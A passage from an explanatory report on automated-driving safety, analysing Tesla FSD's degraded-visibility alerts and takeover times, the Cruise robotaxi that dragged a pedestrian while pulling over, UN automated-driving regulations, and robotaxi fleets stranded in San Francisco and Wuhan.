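speed × (recognition time + alert time + driver's reaction time) + speed² / (2 × braking).

Braking here means the rate at which the car loses speed, about 7 metres per second per second for hard braking on a dry road. Tesla's recognition and alert times are not public, so the first two values in the table are assumptions.

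| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises that its view is impaired | 1 second | 30 metres |
| The system alerts the driver | 0.5 seconds | 15 metres |
| The driver reacts and brakes | 3 seconds | 90 metres |
| The car comes to a stop | 4.3 seconds | 64 metres |
| Total | 8.8 seconds | 199 metres |

The car covers almost half of the distance while the driver is reacting. The total would be 289 metres if the driver needed 6 seconds to react, and 154 metres if the driver was already watching the road and needed 1.5 seconds.

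Small delays in braking make a large difference. If the alert sounds when the stopped car is 150 metres away, a driver who brakes after 2.5 seconds stops with 11 metres to spare. A driver who brakes after 3 seconds hits the stopped car at 28 kilometres per hour, and one who brakes after 4 seconds hits it at 79, with eight times the energy. If the alert comes one second before impact, the stopped car is only 30 metres away, and few drivers would manage to touch the brake.

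In the fog from the earlier example, the software cannot detect a car until it is 54 metres away. Braking from 30 metres per second takes 64 metres, so the vehicle would hit the car even if the system started braking immediately. An alarm about the obstacle would therefore come too late. The system has to warn about the fog while the road immediately ahead is still clear.

Slowing down at that point would improve safety more than reacting faster. With a view of 54 metres, a system that starts to brake within half a second can safely drive at up to 87 kilometres per hour on a dry road. If the car depends on a driver who needs 3 seconds to respond, the safe speed drops to 49 kilometres per hour. Both limits are lower on a wet road.

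### How long drivers take to resume control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies, most of which measured the time from a request to take over until the driver braked or steered. The average was a little under 3 seconds, close to the 3 seconds in the table.

Takeover time varied considerably with the circumstances. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had no handheld device or other visual task, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were also faster when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was only visual or there was no request. Age had no consistent effect.

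Two of these results suggest that a driver using FSD in fog may respond slowly. Someone who has never had to respond to a blinded camera is like a participant in the first takeover of an experiment, when responses are slower than in the third. A driver who is looking at a phone, which Tesla's instructions forbid, will probably also respond more slowly than average. A driver who follows the instructions should be faster, because FSD requires drivers to watch the road, while many of the experiments gave participants another task.

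An average is also a poor basis for a safety limit, because about half of drivers may be slower. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang warn that they analysed the mean time of each group, so individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from these outliers. Times also varied more in conditions with a longer mean. The participants knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them more alert than drivers on a familiar commute.

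A quick response isn't necessarily a good one. A driver can grab the wheel in 2 seconds without understanding why the car asked for help, and Martens and Zhang's analysis did not cover the quality of the takeover. A newer review by Liang and colleagues (2025), *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, examines time and performance together. It cites evidence that drivers who are given more time generally take longer to resume control but do it better, so a short takeover time may show only that the driver had no choice.

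Takeover experiments usually give drivers more time than those in NHTSA's cases had. According to the human-factors site Visual Expert, drivers typically get five to nine seconds between the request to take over and the point where the automation reaches its limit. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 150 to 270 metres in that time. Alerts that come immediately before a crash leave a small fraction of this time, so the research mainly shows that such alerts come far too late to be useful.

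### A quieter alert and fewer false alarms

In 2024, Tesla changed the alert that tells drivers FSD is degraded from red with a chime to yellow without one. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. It has also asked whether drivers can swipe such alerts away or turn them off.

The milder alert is arguably reasonable. If FSD is often slightly degraded but not in danger, a red warning with a chime would interrupt drivers unnecessarily, and they would learn to ignore it. Yellow usually means caution in a car, and red means the driver must act at once. A driver who has already noticed the low sun may need only a reminder.

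But a silent message reaches only a driver who looks at the display. In glare or fog, the driver should be watching the road, and an inattentive driver, who most needs the alert, may not see it. The results from Zhang and colleagues also support using sound or vibration. If the driver reacts one second later because there is no chime, a collision at 28 kilometres per hour can become one at 79, as in the earlier example.

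Tesla could keep the quiet alert for mild degradation and add a sound when the cameras' visible range falls below the car's stopping distance. This would limit the number of chimes while keeping the most important ones. It would work only if the detector can tell the two situations apart, which NHTSA doubts.

Tesla also has reasons to avoid unnecessary braking. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating complaints that Teslas slowed down unexpectedly. An oversensitive detector of blinded cameras could cause more of these sudden slowdowns, which may lead to rear-end collisions on motorways. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards.

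On the day it sent that letter, NHTSA closed the older investigation, which covered 695,000 cars, citing a "low demonstrated hazard", according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If unnecessary slowdowns are a minor danger and undetected obstacles can kill, the detector's threshold should be low. But the finding applies only to the number and severity of slowdowns that drivers had experienced. A much more sensitive detector could cause more of them, so gentle slowing would be a better first response than hard braking.

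### Tesla's position

Tesla's main defence is that FSD is a driver-assistance system. ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reports that the company has repeatedly said the system cannot drive itself and drivers must be ready to intervene. An attentive driver can see fog or a low sun and brake before any alert. On this view, the alert is extra protection, and the driver remains responsible even if it comes late.

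The weakness of this argument is that drivers can see the fog but can't tell how well the cameras see through it. A driver whose car has handled ten foggy mornings has good reason to expect it to handle the eleventh. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA observed that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain.

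Tesla's publicity may have added to the confusion. The 2026 letter lists 15 public statements, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". When a user asked whether FSD now allowed texting, Musk replied that it did, depending on the traffic. In April 2025, he had told investors that the car would gradually require less attention from drivers (Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*).

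Later that year, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla about a function that suggested FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy. She was concerned that it encouraged people to rely on FSD when they might be unable to supervise it. A drowsy driver would also be slower to respond to a degradation alert.

To deal with glare, Tesla uses what Musk calls direct photon counting. A camera sensor measures how much light falls on each pixel, and a processor normally turns these measurements into a picture that looks right to people. This conversion discards detail in very bright and very dark areas. If the sensor records 4,096 levels of brightness and the picture has only 256, raw values of 4,000 and 4,010 can become the same shade of white. Musk told investors on the April 2025 call that Tesla's software bypasses the processor and uses the sensor data directly, which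 lets the car drive almost straight at the sun. He also said the car sees in fog as well as people do, and probably slightly better.

The claim about glare is partly plausible, because raw data can preserve a faint outline that the processed picture loses. But a pixel that has reached its maximum records 4,095 however much more light hits it, so software cannot recover the difference. Fog, dust and a dirty windscreen scatter light before it reaches the sensor, so bypassing the processor does not remove their effect. Musk gave no measurements on the call. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for its tests, a list of the cars that have the feature, and an assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

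When an analyst raised the subject again in April 2026, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, said the company had changed its cameras some months earlier and that NHTSA's filing concerned older vehicles. But the investigation includes cars up to model year 2026. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the FSD software, added that recent versions make FSD unavailable if residue or something similar keeps a camera from seeing clearly. Musk also advised owners to clean the inside of the windscreen, according to EVwire's *Tesla TSLA Q1 2026 earnings call full transcript*.

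Refusing to start with a dirty windscreen makes sense, because residue builds up slowly and the car can check for it while parked. But fog banks and low sun appear when the car is already moving fast and has to slow down or hand over control. Elluswamy's answer did not cover that case.

Tesla's replies to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on alert thresholds, false braking and the details of each crash. By early December, Tesla's answers were not public, and NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

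### The UN rule for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane-keeping systems, including how they hand control back to the driver. These systems drive on motorways and similar roads while the person in the driver's seat may look away. Many countries in Europe and Asia use the regulation to approve cars, but the United States does not. Its first version limited the systems to 60 kilometres per hour, and amendments raised the limit to 130. It does not apply to FSD (Supervised), which keeps the driver responsible at all times.

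When the system reaches its limits, it must issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. The demand must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and within 4 seconds it must become more insistent and include vibration. The system keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second per second. After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre immediately.

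At 30 metres per second, a car that kept its speed for the full 10 seconds would travel 300 metres, and braking at the permitted rate would take another 112 metres. The regulation gives even a driver who reacts slowly a reasonable chance to respond, but it also relies on the system to drive safely for those 300 metres, which the system cannot do if its visibility has dropped to 54 metres.

The regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to plan for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. The system must detect these conditions and compensate, for example by slowing down, returning control to the driver or not switching on. For systems limited to 60 kilometres per hour, the sensors must have a forward range of at least 46 metres. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or steer at once, whether or not it has already asked the driver to take over.

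A car that slowed by 2 metres per second every second after entering the fog would reach 87 kilometres per hour in about 3 seconds, slow enough to stop within the distance it could see. It could do this during the transition demand, before the driver had responded. A car that relies on supervision could do the same if its detector recognised the fog in time.

Stopping in a motorway lane is more dangerous in fog, because the drivers behind cannot see far either. The amended regulation allows systems with the necessary sensors to change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach the hard shoulder. The car must be able to detect traffic beside and behind it, which may still be possible when low sun has blinded only its forward cameras.

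## The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

Pulling over takes a car out of traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is in the way. On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then drove forward to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published a partly blacked-out version of Exponent's findings with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines from the two documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

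### From the first impact to the final stop

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. The pedestrian then began to cross ahead of them, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Times in the table start from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 seconds | The pedestrian steps into the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is moving at 9 km/h |
| −5.3 seconds | She leaves that lane; the robotaxi has reached 22 km/h |
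| −4.7 seconds | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 seconds | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 seconds | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 seconds | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering at 31 km/h |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel runs over her |
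| 1.78 seconds | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 seconds | It moves off again and reaches up to 12 km/h |
| 3.8 seconds | Its traction control reacts to a slipping wheel |
| 5.8 seconds | Its software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 seconds | It comes to rest with the pedestrian still underneath |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her if its software had requested braking as soon as she landed in the lane. It requested braking half a second later, when she was about 2 metres away. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because drivers need more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect.

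But the software had an earlier warning. It was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths pointed to a collision almost 2 seconds before the Nissan hit her. It checked those paths for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route and ignored the conflict between them. Exponent concludes in its summary that the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, because such a reaction would have left 2 seconds to start braking.

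Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for more than doubling its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, before the Nissan was involved. It sped up because its software predicted that she would clear the lane in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a person in a crosswalk.

### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

Cruise's software registered a collision when readings from several sources exceeded a threshold. It then classed the object as a motor vehicle or a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, and estimated whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right. It used this information to estimate the severity of the collision and choose how to stop.

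The software was designed to treat anything it could not identify as a vulnerable road user, so losing track of what the object was did not cause the wrong response. The error was in where the software located the impact, which it determined from where it had been tracking objects just before. The pedestrian was so close to the bumper that the car's own body hid most of her from its lidars, leaving only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one.

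The car misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop, but after a side impact, it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane, nearest the kerb. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software calculated that it still had to move. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car from moving and dragging the pedestrian.

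Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The sensors and computers worked as intended, but the design did not account for a person lying against the bumper.

### Why the car diagnosed a wheel fault

Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet (30 metres) when looking for a place to pull over. This car stopped after about 20 feet (6 metres) because of a monitor unrelated to detecting pedestrians.

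The left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the other three. The software added up the difference over time, and 4 seconds after the car moved off, the total was large enough to trigger a degraded state that required the car to stop. According to the investigation, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was a big enough deal to fix the cars*, the diagnostic indicated a failed wheel speed sensor. But the sensor was correctly measuring a wheel that was spinning on the pedestrian's leg.

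A check of this kind uses a residual such as

offset = ∫ (speed of one wheel − average speed of the other three) dt.

If three wheels roll at 1 metre per second and the fourth spins at 3, the offset grows by 2 metres every second. Wheels also turn at different rates in a bend or on a wet patch, so the threshold has to allow for some offset, which delays the alarm.

A failed sensor and a trapped person can produce the same offset, but recent events can make one explanation far more likely. Suppose a wheel sensor fails once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it fails in any given 4 seconds is then about one in 9 million. Suppose also that one in 100 pedestrians hit by a car ends up underneath it, and that one in ten of those interferes with a wheel enough to trigger the monitor. The chance of both is one in 1,000. Just after a collision with a pedestrian, an offset would therefore be about 9,000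 times as likely to come from a trapped person as from a coincidental sensor failure. Even if these guesses made that ratio 100 times too high, a trapped person would still be the more likely explanation.

Software that made this comparison would brake hard. According to Exponent, the wheel monitor caused an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that Cruise's documents define the response as gradual slowing. The car took 3 seconds to stop. Hard braking, at 7 m/s², would have stopped it in half a second even from its highest speed during the manoeuvre.

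### The minimal risk condition and three ways to reach it

The standard terms for such manoeuvres come from J3016, the engineering society SAE International's definitions for driving automation. J3016 calls the continuous work of steering, braking and watching the road the "dynamic driving task". When the automated system can no longer perform this task, the fallback is for a person to take over or for the vehicle to reach a "minimal risk condition". In a level 3 system, a person must be ready to take over. At levels 4 and 5, which include robotaxis, the system must manage the fallback itself.

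J3016 describes the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman stresses that the risk need not be the lowest possible, and that J3016 says it is not a safety standard. A car can therefore meet the definition even if it stops in a poor place or injures someone on the way to a good one.

The safest manoeuvre depends on the state of the car and what is around it. Each option relies on information that the software may have wrong.

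| Manoeuvre | What the software must have right about the car | What it must have right about the surroundings | An error that makes the manoeuvre harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane and stay there | The brakes work | Drivers behind can see the car and stop in time | It mistakes a minor sensor fault for a serious one and stops in fast traffic |
| Pull over | Steering, brakes and close-range sensing work | The path to the roadside is clear, and nobody is under the car | It places a person beside the car who is actually underneath |
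| Drive on to a safer place | The fault is mild and will not soon get worse | The collision, if there was one, injured nobody | It classes failing brakes as a minor fault |

Cruise grouped faults into five degraded states by how well the car could still drive. In the first, the car kept working until the end of its shift. In the second, it could finish its trip and return to the depot under stricter limits. In the third, it pulled over. In the fourth, it slowed gradually to a stop, avoiding places such as junctions. In the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane.

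This scale measures only the condition of the car. Cruise handled collisions with a separate procedure, which on 2 October triggered a pullover while the car was healthy. Four seconds later, the fault monitor triggered a stop instead because of a supposed wheel fault. Stopping was better, but only by luck. If the software had ranked the fault one level lower, in the third state, the prescribed response would again have been to pull over.

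### Whether a car should stay still after a collision

Koopman argues that after any collision it detects, a car should wait briefly for remote assistance and should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

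A rule to stay still when uncertain might not have stopped this car, because its software had firmly classified the collision as a side impact. Koopman's rule would have worked better because it depends on what has happened, regardless of whether the software is uncertain. The car had begun tracking the pedestrian 38 seconds before the impact, then lost track of her and hit something it treated as a possible person. A program could keep a list of the people near the car and, after a collision, hold the car still until it had found each of them or a remote worker had confirmed where they were.

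The main objection is that a stationary car is itself a hazard. In Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, which concerns a different defect, the company acknowledged that unexpected braking can lead to rear-end collisions. A car that has already stopped should stay where it is as long as

probability that someone is trapped × harm of moving > probability of a crash from behind × harm of that crash.

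Suppose the two harms are equal and there is a one in 100 chance that someone is trapped. On a city street where a stopped car with flashing lights has a one in 10,000 chance per minute of causing a serious crash, the car could wait 100 minutes before the risk from waiting equalled the risk from moving. Emergency services reached the Cruise car after 8 minutes, and the risk from waiting that long would be about one in 1,250. On a motorway where the chance of a serious crash was one in 100 per minute, the car could wait only one minute.

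These rates are invented, but the difference between the two roads is large enough to matter more than the exact values. At city speeds, Koopman's advice is sound, especially since 30 seconds may be enough for someone to check the camera images. On a motorway, a crash from behind could also kill the trapped person. A short deadline would make sense there, but moving the car when the deadline expires could still kill someone underneath.

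The wait helps only if the remote worker interprets the situation correctly. Cruise's remote assistance centre classed this crash as a minor collision, even though its staff had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet. A worker who relied on that label might have allowed the car to pull over. The left-side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, so a better procedure would require the worker to look for the person before releasing the car. The worker also needs a connection and enough time, which may be lacking when many vehicles stop at once.

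Cruise's robotaxis had repeatedly blocked streets and emergency vehicles in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have encouraged Cruise to design them to keep moving. But delaying traffic does much less harm than driving with a person under the car. Exponent, too, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

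### What the recall changed

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve its detection of pedestrians under a car or outside the area very close to it. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the evidence did not justify grounding the fleet. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing it of failing to disclose that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise paused all its driverless cars two days later, after other cars with the same collision software had stayed in service for more than three weeks following the crash.

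Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers the software in 950 vehicles. It says the software could make a car pull over when it should stay still, after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise searched its driving records and ran simulations to find out when this could happen again, which took about three weeks because the circumstances were so rare.

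In response, Cruise updated its collision detection software. It reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before returning those cars to service.

Cruise does not explain in the filing how the new software recognises such a collision, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would also work for a person in a different position. Nor does Cruise mention a new sensor under the car, a requirement to wait for remote staff, or the map error that helped set the car moving. The recall therefore establishes only that Cruise fixed its response to one crash, which is less than Koopman's rule requires.

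The recall also did not address how the car had driven before the impact. NHTSA separately investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two versions with the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. The other version, a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, leaves each country to put the requirements into its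 own law.

CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official of the UN working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives a date about a month after the vote. January is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because countries have six months to object under the 1958 agreement.

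According to AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish systems that need a fallback user from those that do not. A system that needs one must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must enter a "mitigated risk condition". This term is more accurate than "minimal risk condition" because it implies only that the risk is lower. The system must also be at least as safe as a competent human driver at avoiding reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries.

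A record of the negotiations in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* notes that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service and its safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. Much therefore depends on what the manufacturer considers foreseeable. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether a car could have tracked the pedestrian in this crash. A safety case written by people who thought that way might have left out the possibility of a person under the bumper, unless the authority reviewing it had asked about that.

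The reporting requirements may also miss warning signs. In an April 2026 note summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that manufacturers would have to report a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict on the way there. The text did not define an unsafe place to stop. The Cruise car reached a stable stop, but dragged the pedestrian on the way. Such a serious injury would presumably have to be reported for other reasons, but a near miss during the same manoeuvre might not be.

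The United States backed the regulation but is not bound to apply it as written. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process to adopt all or part of such a text, and must tell the forum why if it cannot. The UN working group is already preparing amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

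## Robotaxi fleets stranded in San Francisco and Wuhan

A robotaxi that stays still until a person has checked its surroundings needs that person to respond quickly. In three incidents between December 2025 and July 2026, dozens or hundreds of robotaxis were stranded in traffic at about the same time, and help was slow to reach them. Two involved Waymo, a sister company of Google, in San Francisco. The third involved Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, in Wuhan.

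### How a robotaxi asks for help

Waymo's cars drive themselves, but they contact a remote team when their software cannot settle how to proceed. The person who answers does not take control of the car, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. Waymo described the process in 2024 roughly as follows:

1. The software meets something it cannot interpret with enough confidence, such as cones that may or may not close a lane.
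2. The car sends a question to an assistant, who can see live pictures from its cameras and a computer model of what its sensors have detected.
3. The assistant answers the question, marks a lane as closed or proposes a path.
4. The software compares the answer with its own sensor data and decides whether to follow it.

The software keeps processing sensor data while the car waits, so the car can drive on without a response if the obstacle clears. But a power cut may keep a traffic light dark for hours. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators, that cars that send a request about a dark light "wait until their requests are addressed". Waymo mentions no time limit after which the car would act without a response.

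A car also needs a rule for what to do when it loses its connection and cannot get an answer. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the law professor Smith, applies the automation levels of SAE J3016 to both situations. A car that keeps driving safely, or reaches a minimal risk condition without help, belongs at level 4. A car that pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, which requires a person ready to take over. Smith did not know which description fitted Waymo's cars.

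### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. In some cases, a car also requests confirmation from an assistant before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the outage.

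In its filing to the commission, Waymo reports that the lights began to fail at noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the next few hours. At about 3 p.m., it began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

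The city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, gave a different account, telling a city hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars had begun almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reports. At the same hearing, Waymo said it had not suspended the service earlier because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the electricity company's forecasts of when power would return had been too optimistic.

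Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the commission's definition. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so the city's transport authority, SFCTA (2026), confuses stops with cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

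The count is a poor measure of the disruption. Waymo points out that it includes ordinary waits in heavy traffic, but a car that blocked a junction for 50 minutes also counts the same as one that waited for two minutes. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the hearing how long the stopped cars had obstructed traffic.

According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews called to two fires, including the one at the substation that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent up to 53 minutes on hold, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* also reports. Waymo said that the surge in requests from its cars had slowed the hotline too, so the same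 overload delayed both the cars and the fire crews trying to get them moved.

Koopman, quoted by Fortune, called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's timeline supports this view, because the same software had handled dark traffic lights for hours before the backlog formed. But the software also made cars wait for an answer however long it took, so they blocked junctions when answers were slow.

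### How a queue of requests grows

Suppose ten assistants each take two minutes per request. Together, they can clear 300 requests an hour. If 600 arrive every hour, the queue grows by 300 an hour, so 150 cars are waiting after half an hour. A new request then waits 30 minutes.

The queue shrinks much more slowly than it grew if requests stay above normal. If requests fall to 200 an hour, the assistants shorten the queue by only 100 an hour and need another hour and a half to clear it, so half an hour of overload causes two hours of delays.

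Waits also get longer before the assistants reach full capacity, because requests come in clusters. Erlang C, a formula developed for telephone exchanges, gives the following average waits for the same ten assistants if requests arrive at random and handling times vary around an average of two minutes.

| Requests an hour | Share of capacity | Average wait for an answer to begin |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 1 second |
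| 240 | 80% | 25 seconds |
| 270 | 90% | 80 seconds |
| 285 | 95% | A little over 3 minutes |
| 600 | 200% | Grows by a minute every minute |

A company whose assistants are busy 90% of the time looks efficient on an ordinary day, but an 11% rise in requests would use up all its capacity.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all of them were on duty and took two minutes per request, they could handle 2,100 requests an hour. Even if the cars had asked for help at every one of the 7,000 dark traffic lights they crossed, they would have made only about 640 requests an hour on average between noon and 11 p.m. The backlog probably formed because requests came in a sharp burst, took far longer than two minutes, or reached only some of the assistants, who also serve other cities. At the hearing, Waymo would not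 say how many assistants it has per car.

Smith suggests another possible cause, which he has observed elsewhere in the industry. If a company sorts and assigns requests badly, delays can grow far longer than a staff shortage would explain. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking one another. When four cars are stuck behind a fifth, answering requests from the four at the back frees none of them. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that if the first car in such a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights" (*San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*, 2026).

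One answer can sometimes serve several cars. If the 150 waiting requests in the example come from 30 junctions, and the assistants answer once per junction, they need 6 minutes instead of 30. However, a wrong answer would send an average of five cars into a junction instead of one.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The Apollo Go cars in Wuhan began to stall at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), and some stopped on an expressway. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, Reuters (2026) reported. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city. Police said passengers got out safely and nobody was injured. The doors could be opened, but the officer said some passengers had hesitated to get out.

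Other reports describe more serious trouble. Wang (2026) writes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that passengers were stranded for hours and that videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting the stopped cars. The trade site Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that some cars stood in the main lanes of the ring expressway for over 30 minutes. Passengers struggled to reach customer service, and the app still showed their trips as normal. If so, the trip-tracking system had missed the failure.

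Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", a vague term, and continued to investigate. Apollo Go's customer service blamed "network abnormalities", according to EVMagz, while a representative told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that they knew of no wider malfunction. Baidu had not given a cause when Caixin Global reported on the incident on 2 April.

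Experts cited by Internet Info Agency suspected that the cars had lost their connection to the remote team. This would explain why so many cars stopped at once, but so would a faulty software update or a failed central server. The number of stopped cars is only weak evidence of the cause. If about 100 of more than 1,000 stopped, the failure probably did not affect a service that every car needs all the time, but the officer's figure of 100 was a minimum, and some of the other cars may not have been on the road.

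If the cars did stop because they had lost their connection, they were following a rule too simple for an expressway. A car with working cameras, steering and brakes can usually drive to the hard shoulder or the next exit without remote advice.

### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Independence Day fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED reports that more than 30 Waymos blocked the show's only parking area for hours. The gridlock kept many people in the area until early Sunday morning, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

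It is unclear how much of the jam the robotaxis caused. In a letter to the city, Uber blamed Waymo for key obstructions, but the two companies compete for passengers there. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) names several other factors, including the number of cars. The bridge was also closed. Waymo said that "extreme traffic congestion" had disrupted several of its cars, but this doesn't explain how much those cars added to the congestion.

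Many people in the area lost mobile phone service. If the cars lost it too, assistants could not have helped them, however many were available. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without communications stays stuck, and that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at the same time.

More assistants could not have moved a car with an empty battery either. An electric car in a jam keeps powering its computers and sensors while barely moving, so it needs enough reserve charge for hours of waiting as well as the drive back. Waymo's improvements after the blackout mainly concerned dark traffic lights, so they did little to address flat batteries and closed roads.

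Mayor Daniel Lurie later wrote to the state that, according to reports, the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed" that night (quoted in ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). If the reports are right, police and firefighters could not rely on moving the cars themselves, the last resort when remote help fails.

### Why a rule that is safe for one car can fail for a fleet

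When one car stops to request help, it delays a few people for a minute and occasionally prevents a crash. An engineer who tests the stopping rule on single cars would have good reason to approve it.

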